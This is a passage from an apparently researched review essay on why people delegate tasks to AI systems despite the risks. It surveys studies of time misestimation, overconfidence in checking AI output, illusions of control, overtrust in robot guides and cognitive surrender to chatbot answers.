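| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People estimated their own speed well but expected to be twice as fast with the AI as they were. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds could have been due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, the AI slowed people down, from 60.2 seconds to 70.2. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average across all tasks, so a faster model would have removed less than half of the time people spent. People did not have the same illusion about human help, expecting to save only about 11 seconds with help from another participant whom the researchers described as highly intelligent.

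People saved effort, but less than they predicted. A person who dislikes mental arithmetic might reasonably use a chatbot that takes just as long but feels easier. "Time spent" in the cost formula should therefore include effort, and a person can count a minute of hard thinking as more than one unit.

In another experiment, 498 participants could choose whether to use the chatbot. They used it for 47% of the tasks, while a separate sample had said they would prefer to use it for 33%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. Participants who chose AI reported slightly more effort than those who did not, which seems to conflict with the table. But people may have turned to the chatbot because they found a task hard, so the other experiment, which used random assignment, gives better evidence about effort.

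Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. In the last experiment, some of the 592 participants did two tasks with AI and others did them alone, and then everyone chose whether to use AI for later tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. The experiment took place in one session, so these differences may reflect a short-lived tendency to keep working the same way.

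In the worked example, an illusion of this size would matter less than it might seem. Suppose both ways of using the AI take twice as long as the person thinks, so that the real times are 4 minutes unchecked and 20 checked. Working alone then becomes the best choice above E = 1,000 instead of 2,000. A person who still relies on the old figures will sometimes choose wrongly, but a wrong choice will never lose them more than 10 minutes on a task.

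The experiments tested only the part of the formula that concerns time and effort. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether participants thought the AI inferior or saw any risk in using it, and a wrong answer did no damage. The AI may not have been the weaker party, since 2.3% of answers from people using it were wrong or low-quality, compared with 4.7% from people working alone. The researchers discarded these answers before comparing times. The results show that people will use AI to avoid very small amounts of work, but not what they do when a mistake would hurt them.

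### Perceived benefit and perceived risk

In the cost formula, delegation is a trade between what people gain and what they might lose. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 adults in Germany to study how people weigh the two. Each participant read 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, and rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they found it overall.

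The researchers then used each statement's average perceived risk and benefit to predict its average overall rating. Benefit was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of +0.672 compared with −0.490 for risk. People's ratings of a development were not significantly related to how likely they thought it was.

Participants viewed AI unfavourably on average, but they approved of some uses they considered risky. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average statement about AI scored +34.7 for risk, −5.2 for benefit and −19.7 overall. Cars that AI drives independently scored +36.1 for risk and +22.3 for benefit, but were still rated slightly positively overall, at +3.6. AI that carries out medical diagnoses scored +20.9 for risk, +32.3 for benefit and +16.0 overall.

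Risk and benefit together explained 96.5% of the variance in the overall ratings, which is very high for a survey. One reason is that averaging over many people removes most of their individual differences. Another may be that calling something "useful" is close to calling it "positive", which could also partly explain why the ratings were more strongly related to benefit than to risk. Some statements, such as one about criminals misusing AI, do not describe uses that anyone would weigh up for themselves.

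Participants who saw more benefit in AI also tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.639. The formula treats the time saved and the seriousness of an error as separate quantities, and a task can score high on both. If the prospect of a benefit makes people notice less of the risk, they accept that risk less knowingly than the formula assumes. The survey cannot show whether this happens, since some people may use AI for things that are both useful and safe.

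Expertise does not seem to make people weigh risk more heavily. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. A survey of 3,524 US adults, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, found that perceived benefit shaped people's attitudes to using AI but not to governing it. Someone can therefore use a system because it is useful and still want the government to restrict it.

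The best evidence on benefit and risk for AI agents comes from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 289 US adults with experience of AI. It covered 45 possible uses of agents, from finding recipes to managing money. People who expected to save money by using an agent wanted it to do more of the task. Once the researchers accounted for other factors, concern about privacy had no connection with how much people wanted to delegate. Under the cost formula, a risk that worries people should make them delegate less, so either they thought the benefit outweighed it or they didn't consider it when answering. People who trusted the agent more also wanted it to do more, which suggests that the people keenest to delegate don't have a low opinion of AI.

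Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents to judge imaginary situations, and the German survey also measured attitudes rather than use. So neither study shows that anyone took a risk or thought the AI was less capable than they were.

### Rare losses and hidden costs

The cost formula is only as good as the person's estimates of how likely an error is and how much time it would waste, and rare, very large losses are the hardest to estimate. In the worked example with E = 100, unchecked delegation takes an expected 12 minutes and working alone takes 35, a saving of 23 minutes. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that the AI causes a disaster that takes 50,000 minutes to fix, or nearly five months of full-time work. That risk adds an expected 50 minutes per task, more than twice the saving. Yet someone who hands over 100 such tasks has about a 90% chance of never seeing the disaster, so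 as far as they can tell from experience, delegation saves them time.

Summer Yue had this kind of evidence when she connected OpenClaw to her real inbox. She had seen the agent work well for weeks, but only on a small inbox of unimportant mail. Mistakes in her real inbox would do more harm and, if she is right that its size caused the failure, were also more likely.

The formula can mislead even someone who knows the odds, because it treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 50,000 minutes as equal to a certain loss of 50 minutes. Most people could spare 50 minutes, but few could spare five months of full-time work. This is why people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, and why someone who could not recover from a loss should demand a larger saving before delegating. Huang and colleagues' model has the same weakness, because it treats every failure as equally bad. An extension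 of the model lets the quality of the work vary by degrees, but the calculation still uses only the average.

Some harms stay hidden even after they occur. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents negotiated with each other, and consumers with weaker models got systematically worse deals. A buyer in that position doesn't see the price a better negotiator would have got. Skills can also fade with disuse, too gradually for anyone to connect the loss with a particular task. When part of the harm falls on other people, the user may never hear of it.

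Leaving out such losses can do much more harm than misjudging time. Suppose an error loses the user 3,000 minutes, but they are aware of only 150. Unchecked delegation then looks like the best choice, with a total of 17 minutes. The true total is 302, compared with 180 for working alone, so the user loses 122 minutes on a task that seemed to save them 20. A wish to save effort can explain why they accepted the risk of losing 150 minutes, but not their exposure to the further loss they didn't know about.

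## Confidence in one's own ability to supervise the system

People may catch fewer of an AI system's errors than they think, so checking its work may protect them less than they expect. In the earlier worked example, an error loses the person E = 5,000 minutes. Suppose they believe they catch 80% of the AI's errors but really catch 40%. They expect checking to cut the error rate from 10% to 2%, which would make delegating take 10 + 0.02 × 5,000 = 110 minutes on average. The error rate is really 6%, so delegating takes 310 minutes on average. Doing the task alone takes 280, so they lose 30 minutes by delegating when they expected to save 170.

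This person could meet all three conditions of the puzzle, but they knowingly accept only a 2% chance of an error. They don't know about the other 4 percentage points of risk.

Overrating one's skill at the task itself has the opposite effect. With E = 1,000, a person who makes errors 5% of the time but thinks the rate is 2% would put the total for working alone at 50 minutes instead of 80. They would do the task themselves, although the total for delegating and checking the result is only 70.

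Psychologists distinguish overestimation, which is believing one's own performance to be better than it is, from overplacement, which is wrongly believing that one performs better than others or than a machine. People can make either mistake about their ability to do a task, to supervise someone else's work on it, or both.

### People who overrate their skill at the task

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested 249 people on multiple-choice logical reasoning questions. Participants answered each question alone, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. The AI got four of every six questions right. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who judged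 their score correctly. The overestimators also got fewer final answers right, 45% compared with 61%.

Overestimation may not have caused these refusals. Participants estimated their score with the AI's help, and turning down good advice lowered their actual score. That alone made those who refused it more likely to count as overestimators.

About half the participants then worked through four more questions with feedback and explanations of the correct answers. Among those who had misjudged their score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. On questions where they first disagreed with the AI, the overestimators' accuracy rose from 27% to 41%, but this gain narrowly missed the researchers' strict significance threshold. Among people who had underestimated themselves, accuracy across all questions fell from 73% to 55%. Both changes could partly be regression to the mean, since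 people who do unusually badly or well on one short test tend to score closer to average on the next. He and colleagues measured overestimation but did not ask whether participants thought they were better than the AI. Participants also lost only a £0.10 bonus for each wrong answer.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) surveyed 896 US adults and also found that the more safely people thought they drove compared with others, the safer a driverless car had to be before they would ride in it. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, when the true median must be 50%.

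In another study, Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 participants that most people wrongly think they are above average. This lowered participants' ratings of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. Those who were told this also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not detectably less from driverless cars. Inflated self-ratings may therefore not be why people demand so much safety from driverless cars. Cautious people, for example, might both rate themselves as safe drivers and insist on safe cars. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody faced a real risk.

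A study of lie detection comes closer to measuring perceived inferiority. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements, such as an account of a car accident, were true. Next to each statement, participants saw a verdict that the researchers had made up and attributed to an AI lie detector. Some participants were told that the AI was right 89% of the time and others 54%, and the verdicts they saw were right at the stated rates.

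Participants would have done better to copy the accurate AI's verdicts. The researchers measured performance by the probability that a random true statement gets a more "truthful" score than a random lie, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI reached 0.90, but participants who saw its verdicts reached only 0.76. They moved the judgement towards "truthful" by an average of 17 points on a 100-point scale when the AI called a statement a lie, but towards "lie" by only about 3 points when it called a statement true.

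After the task, participants compared their own performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the AI did better) to 10 (they did better). Those with the accurate AI gave an average of 5.95, slightly above the midpoint of 5.5, even though the AI had clearly outperformed them. This is overplacement. Across both groups, people who thought they did better than the AI also departed further from its verdicts, with a correlation of 0.34. But because they answered after the task, they may have raised their opinion of themselves to fit what they had done. Reluctance to call someone a liar probably also led participants to depart from the AI's verdicts, since they resisted accusations much more than verdicts of honesty.

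In these settings, people who believe they are better than the system tend to use it less. This makes it harder to explain why people knowingly accept risk from AI they regard as inferior. However, the AI in the two experiments only gave advice, so people who ignored it relied on their own judgement. An AI agent's actions stand unless someone intervenes. Someone confident in their own judgement might therefore reject an AI's advice but still let an agent act, assuming they would step in if it went wrong. None of these three studies tested this.

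### The feeling of being in control

People have an illusion of control when they believe they have more influence over an outcome than they do. Ellen Langer introduced the idea in 1975 with experiments that included a lottery, in which some people chose their own ticket and others received one. When the experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back, people who had chosen theirs were twice as likely to refuse. They wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others, even though choosing a ticket could not change its chance of winning.

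A high asking price does not prove that people thought their ticket was more likely to win. They may have liked the ticket they picked, or expected to regret selling it. Langer's finding had more than 5,000 citations on Google Scholar by the time Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) examined the belief itself in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, which reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it actually made that outcome more likely.

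Earlier experiments had already cast doubt on the illusion of control. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger, Perner and two colleagues, who tried to replicate Langer's and similar results in four experiments and failed each time. *Click’n’Roll*, a study that used financial incentives, found no evidence of the illusion either when participants had control over the choice of a lottery or when they had control over how the chance event was settled.

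People have no control over a lottery, but a supervisor usually has some control over a system. Collins's blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* describes an experiment by Gino, Sharek and Moore that varied how much control people had. Participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. They tended to overestimate their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, but underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time. They judged their control accurately only when clicking always worked.

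People may therefore overrate their control only when they have little of it, because their guesses seem to fall too close to the middle of the range. If this applies to AI agents, the people with the least oversight are the most likely to overrate it. Summer Yue, for example, had little control over OpenClaw until she reached her computer. The claim that people can always switch an AI system off may rest on the same kind of guess.

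Even a little real control can make people more willing to use a system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for ways to reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms that outperform people, often after seeing them err. In three studies, participants with a financial incentive to forecast accurately chose between using their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when they could make only very limited changes.

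Participants really could change the forecasts, so this is not an illusion of control in Langer's sense. Being able to change them also improved their performance. But this benefit depends on the algorithm being good and on people not making its results worse. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which a lie-detection algorithm alone was right 69% of the time. When people could overrule its verdicts or adjust them within limits, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

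The forecasting studies suggest one way people could come to accept a system they consider inferior. A button that lets the user approve or reject each action might persuade someone to try an agent they would otherwise refuse. If very little control is enough to win them over, they may not consider how many errors it lets them prevent. This goes beyond what Dietvorst and colleagues tested, because their participants risked a poor forecast, whereas an agent's user could lose files.

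### How many errors supervisors catch

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people supervised an AI agent and how confident they were in the result. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some admitted to accepting work they had not evaluated properly, and one called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. That person knowingly took the risk, without false confidence. Another said that when very busy, they might not notice that they had stopped thinking about the AI's output.

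The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed an automatic test, so participants could see that something was wrong. In the remaining two, its code passed the test but contained a silent defect, which participants could find only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or running their own tests. The instructions explained that passing the automatic test did not guarantee correct code.

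In one task, for example, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), which happens to be close to the 40% in the worked example. The table shows how far they got.

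| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a recorded result | 71 |
| Checked the code beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked for problems related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without taking all these steps. Inactivity was therefore not the main problem. In 23 cases participants did check, but only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases they had the evidence on their screen and misread it.

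After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where a silent defect remained. This is not very surprising, because code with a defect looks correct to someone who has missed it. It is more telling that feedback barely changed their confidence. Halfway through the study, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants had left 26 of 36 silent defects in place by then, yet their average confidence on such tasks only fell from 4.17 to 4.09 afterwards.

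People had a somewhat better sense of how carefully they had checked. They rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. They also spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). Supervisors may therefore learn more by asking themselves how carefully they checked than by asking how sure they are.

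The study did not measure whether participants thought the agent inferior. Participants knew that code could pass the test and still be wrong, so they had some awareness of the risk, but defects did them no harm. One said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high. Participants also had to use the agent, so the results cannot show whether confidence in their own supervision would have led them to choose it. A rating of 4 out of 5 also cannot be treated as a belief that one catches 80% of errors, because participants were rating their confidence in one piece of code, not estimating how many errors they catch.

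### Confidence in oneself or in the AI

People can overestimate how well they do with AI without overestimating their ability to supervise it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), 246 people answered 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average they solved 12.98 problems but believed they had solved 16.50. An earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI had averaged 9.45, so the AI probably helped, though less than participants thought.

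These participants did not regard the AI as inferior. Beforehand, they expected on average to solve 11.64 problems alone and 15.96 with ChatGPT, and they expected ChatGPT to solve 16.54 by itself. Afterwards, they estimated that ChatGPT would have solved 17.74 by itself. Both averages for ChatGPT alone are probably slightly too high, because the spread of the answers shows that some people entered impossible scores above 20. Even so, participants apparently did not think their involvement improved on what ChatGPT would have done alone.

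ChatGPT averaged 13.65 when the researchers ran it alone. Participants overestimated its score by about as much as they overestimated their joint result, so most of their error may have come from overrating the AI. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people overrate their own supervision, but it shows that people can use a system 20 times in a row without learning how often it is wrong.

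Participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their results slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21. Similarly, daily users in the Rutgers survey felt better informed about AI than other people but did no better on a test of their knowledge.

The researchers' second experiment had 452 participants, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that half the group used AI, half did not, and accurate self-assessment earned extra pay. AI users still overestimated their results. Most of them rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question, and they often just copied in the question and accepted the answer. People who do this are hardly supervising the system, so their confidence is weak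 evidence of how they rate their ability to supervise it.

### Whether supervision can be learned

Supervision sometimes works, and people can get better at it. In the coding study, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They checked their code about as often in both rounds, but more of them recognised the defect in the second. By then they had seen their first results, and one participant said an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Participants also readily noticed faulty code when it failed the automatic test. Oversight may therefore depend as much on how easy errors are to see as on the person's vigilance.

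An improvement of this size could change the right decision. In the worked example with E = 5,000, delegating and checking is better than working alone once the person catches more than 46% of the AI's errors. Checked delegation comes to 370 minutes at a catch rate of 28%, 90 more than working alone, and 255 minutes at 51%, 25 less than working alone. Careful checking would still be worthwhile if it took five minutes longer.

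Skill at the task seems to help too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Participants' experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So a person who is right to think they are better than the AI may also be right to trust themselves to supervise it.

Confidence in one's own ability can lead to better oversight. Koch describes Lee and colleagues' survey of 319 people who use AI at work. Those who were more confident in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating and steering the AI's output, while those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically. Koch also cites experiments by Ma and colleagues in which people with a more accurate view of their own ability relied on AI more sensibly and got better results.

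The coding study may not show lasting improvement. Participants had more practice by the second round, and they had just learned that their work could fail, so they may have been more careful only for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The defects were also far more common than they would be in a good agent's output, and finding one error in three pieces of work is different from staying alert for one in a thousand.

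A convincing test of supervision would last for months and use an agent's ordinary work, with a few known errors added so that researchers could count the ones people missed. It would compare supervised work with what the person and the agent each produce alone, and would count the time spent checking. If training helps, people randomly assigned to it should still catch more errors than untrained people long after it ends, without being warned to expect any.

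It would take a further experiment to show that misplaced confidence leads people to accept risk. Researchers could ask people who consider an agent inferior what share of its errors they expect to catch, measure the share they actually catch, and tell half of them the result. If false confidence was the reason they delegated, those who learn that they catch fewer errors than they thought should delegate less when a mistake would be serious. But they might not, since in the driverless-car research, lowering people's opinion of their own driving did not change what they demanded of the cars. If people delegated just as much after learning their true catch rate, that would suggest their confidence was more an excuse for using the agent than the reason they used it.

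## Relying on a system after seeing it fail

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 participants in a staged fire went where a robot pointed, although half had watched it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. False confidence in one's own checking cannot explain why people follow a system they have just seen fail.

### The staged fire

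Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a study whose volunteers, mostly college students, were not told its true purpose. They expected to follow a robot to a conference room, read an article and answer questions. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It led some people straight to the conference room, but took others into the wrong room first and drove around in a circle twice.

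While the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and pointing its white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

The team ran further trials with 16 other people to find out what would deter them from following the robot. In some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed, 11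 of the 16 must have done so in the further trials. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, count only two people who neither followed nor waited, but this barely changes the result.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that only errors during the emergency itself led participants not to follow the robot.

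The experiment was too small to show that the earlier failure made no difference. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, a group of 13 would all follow it about 5% of the time. The experiment does show that following was the normal response. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a later test of 112 people who did not expect an alarm, about 95% of whom followed a robot to a more distant, less familiar exit.

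### Why people followed the robot

The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. Some of that authority probably came from the experimenters, who had told people to follow the robot. The researchers also mention that participants may have kept following it out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment.

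Participants may also have doubted that the danger was real. Several dismissed the smoke as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled it but did not feel in immediate danger. But Wagner and colleagues report that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic, so doubt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A third possibility is that people under stress look for one obvious way out and ignore the others. Many participants said they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues concede that such people may not have known they had a choice. If so, the fact that they followed the robot is weak evidence of how much risk they were willing to accept from it.

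Most participants noticed the robot's earlier mistake. They may have thought it was weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a fire, especially since the robot carried a sign describing evacuation as its job. That would be a poor inference, because both tasks involve finding the way around the same building, but it would let someone trust the robot as an emergency guide despite thinking it was a bad escort.

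The experiment measured what people did and whether they had noticed a failure, but not whether they thought the robot was less capable than they were. The building was unfamiliar, so they may well have assumed the robot had better information about the exits than they did. It is also unclear how many felt at risk.

A study in which a robot asked passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory gives better evidence that people knowingly accept risk. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues found in *Piggybacking Robots* that 3 of 16 people on their own let it in, as did 10 of 14 groups. When the researchers disguised it as a food delivery robot, about 80% of people on their own let it in, according to Wagner and colleagues. Of the 15 participants who identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, 13 still let it in. They exposed themselves and the residents to a danger they had recognized, though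 they may have thought a bomb very unlikely. Opening a door for a robot also doesn't require any opinion of its intelligence.

### The same kind of failure on a screen

The researchers who staged the fire had expected people to abandon a robot that got lost, partly because people did so in simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had online participants find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. The robot led some participants straight to the exit, but with others it wandered before finding the exit or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

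In the first experiment, 106 participants could earn a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. The researchers told them that people typically earned about $1.00 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one and $0.50 without a robot. Anyone who expected a bad robot to fail again therefore had a reason to go without it.

Of the 60 people whose robot failed in the first maze, only 24 said they trusted it in the second, yet 42 (70%) chose to use it again. Of the 30 whose robot did well in the first maze, 25 (83%) chose to use it again. The difference could be due to chance.

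Of the 42 who stayed with the bad robot, 20 did not say they trusted it. Their most common reason was curiosity, which 12 gave. Others who stayed had not realised that the robot had done badly, thought it would improve, or believed they would have done worse alone. The 20 come fairly close to knowingly accepting risk from a system they regard as inferior, because most had reason to expect a poor result and still put money at stake. But the researchers did not ask them whether they were better at mazes than the robot, and a dollar is not much to risk out of curiosity.

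A second experiment, with 129 people, replaced the bonus with a simulated emergency in which participants "survived" only if they escaped the maze within 60 seconds. After the robot failed, 31 of 60 chose it again, compared with 29 of 30 after it had performed well. About 70% chose the robot in the first maze, compared with 85% in the bonus experiment, and many explained that they did not want to trust a machine with their life.

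The researchers conclude that people are more careful about trusting a robot when they imagine losing their life than when they might lose a dollar. That is plausible, but the two experiments used different participants, and the emergency robot also looked different, with waving arms and evacuation signs.

| Experiment | How the robot failed | People who relied on it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staged fire, main experiment | Got lost on the way to the conference room | 13 of 13 |
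| Staged fire, further trials | Broke down beforehand or made an obvious error during the alarm | 11 of 16, plus 2 who waited beside it |
| Virtual maze with a bonus | Wandered or stopped short of the exit | 42 of 60 |
| Virtual maze with an emergency | Wandered or stopped short of the exit | 31 of 60 |

### How checking declines when a system usually works

People can also get into trouble because they have seen too few failures. Automation complacency occurs when people monitor an automated system less because it usually works. At first, they check most of what the system does. Most checks find nothing, so checking begins to seem like wasted effort, and they do it less often or less carefully. Eventually they miss an error. If its effects are slow to appear, they still think the system has a clean record and have no reason to start checking again.

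Checking less is sometimes the right decision. In the earlier worked example, a check takes 8 minutes and catches 40% of the AI's errors. If an error loses the user 1,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile as long as the AI's error rate is above 2%, because at that rate a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 8 minutes. Suppose the user starts with no idea of the error rate and estimates it with a standard rule of thumb, which gives 1/(n + 2) after n outputs without a known error. The estimate falls below 2% after 49 such outputs, and the user stops checking.

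Suppose the true error rate is 3%. Checking is still worthwhile, since it saves an average of 12 minutes and takes 8. But the checks miss 60% of the errors, so the user finds one in only 1.2% of outputs. If the missed errors stay hidden, the chance of finding none in the first 49 outputs is 0.988^49, or about 55%. More than half of such users would stop checking too early, because they calculated correctly but counted outputs with missed errors as error-free.

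Complacent users fit the puzzle less well in one respect, because they are less aware of the risk they are accepting. As their checks keep finding nothing wrong, their estimate of the danger falls. They may still believe that the system makes mistakes but no longer expect one today.

Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that a heavy mental load makes this bias worse, but that it also occurs when people have only one task.

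A general warning may not be enough to stop people from relying on a system's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues told participants that a language model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one experiment, researching the model's answers online made participants more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Knowing that the model could be wrong did not help them identify its errors. They were also answering questions outside their expertise, so they had little reason to regard the model as inferior.

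### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's judgement as one's own without thinking it through. They contrast it with using a tool, such as a calculator, to assist one's own reasoning. They tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 people (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*).

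Participants solved logic puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. The first experiment had 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others.

People opened the chat on more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed over 90% of its correct answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71% when its answer was correct and about 31% when it was wrong. Access also made people more confident, even when the advice was wrong.

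The 80% figure covers only the puzzles on which people chose to ask for help. They may have asked because they were stuck, which would have left them little basis for rejecting a confident answer. The drop from 46% to 31% is better evidence of harm because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups and includes people who never opened the chat.

People who enjoy demanding thought rejected more of the wrong answers, as did people who scored higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People with more general trust in technology were more likely to accept them.

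In another experiment, with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit generally reduced accuracy, but people continued to rely heavily on the chatbot. In the last experiment, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other half. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, it is unclear which of the two helped. They still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, even though they could see when its advice had been wrong.

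Shaw believes people often slip into cognitive surrender without realising it. If so, most of these participants were not knowingly accepting a risk. The experiments measured reliance and confidence, and Dolan does not report whether people thought the chatbot was less capable than they were.

An experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), *Trust and reliance on AI*, comes closer to showing deference. Participants made decisions under uncertainty that affected their pay. Merely knowing that advice came from AI led them to follow it even when it contradicted the information they had and their own assessment, and they often lost money as a result. They had reason to think the AI was wrong in those cases, which most studies don't establish, but they may still have considered it the better judge in general.

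Giving people more answers to compare does not reliably help them catch an AI's mistakes. In another of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, showing arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI system's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the system had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted the AI's good suggestions. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but only 5.3 points, and not statistically significant, where it was wrong.

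### How quickly people change their opinion of a system

People who keep using a system after it fails may have been slow to lower their opinion of it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, with 240 people who did three tasks for ten rounds each. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about images. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

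The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a belief in the light of new evidence. Each person's starting belief has a level and a firmness, n₀, which works like a number of earlier observations. If m is the Bayesian estimate of the AI's accuracy before round t, and f is 1 when the AI is right and 0 when it is wrong, the estimate should change by

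(f − m) / (n₀ + t)

Suppose a person first thinks the AI is 80% accurate, as firmly as if they had seen it answer nine questions. If its first answer is wrong, their estimate should fall by 0.8 / (9 + 1), or 8 percentage points. If it gets seven of its first ten answers wrong, their estimate should be about 54%.

On average, participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the rule prescribes. At that rate, the person in the example would still think the AI was 67% accurate after ten rounds, when its true accuracy is 30%. Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher, even though the tasks had little in common.

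The "half" depends on how the researchers worked out how firm people's beliefs were. They asked participants in advance what they would think after one more correct or wrong answer. People who overstate how strongly they would react will later seem slow to change their minds. The estimate did stay between 0.47 and 0.52 when the researchers handled inconsistent answers in different ways.

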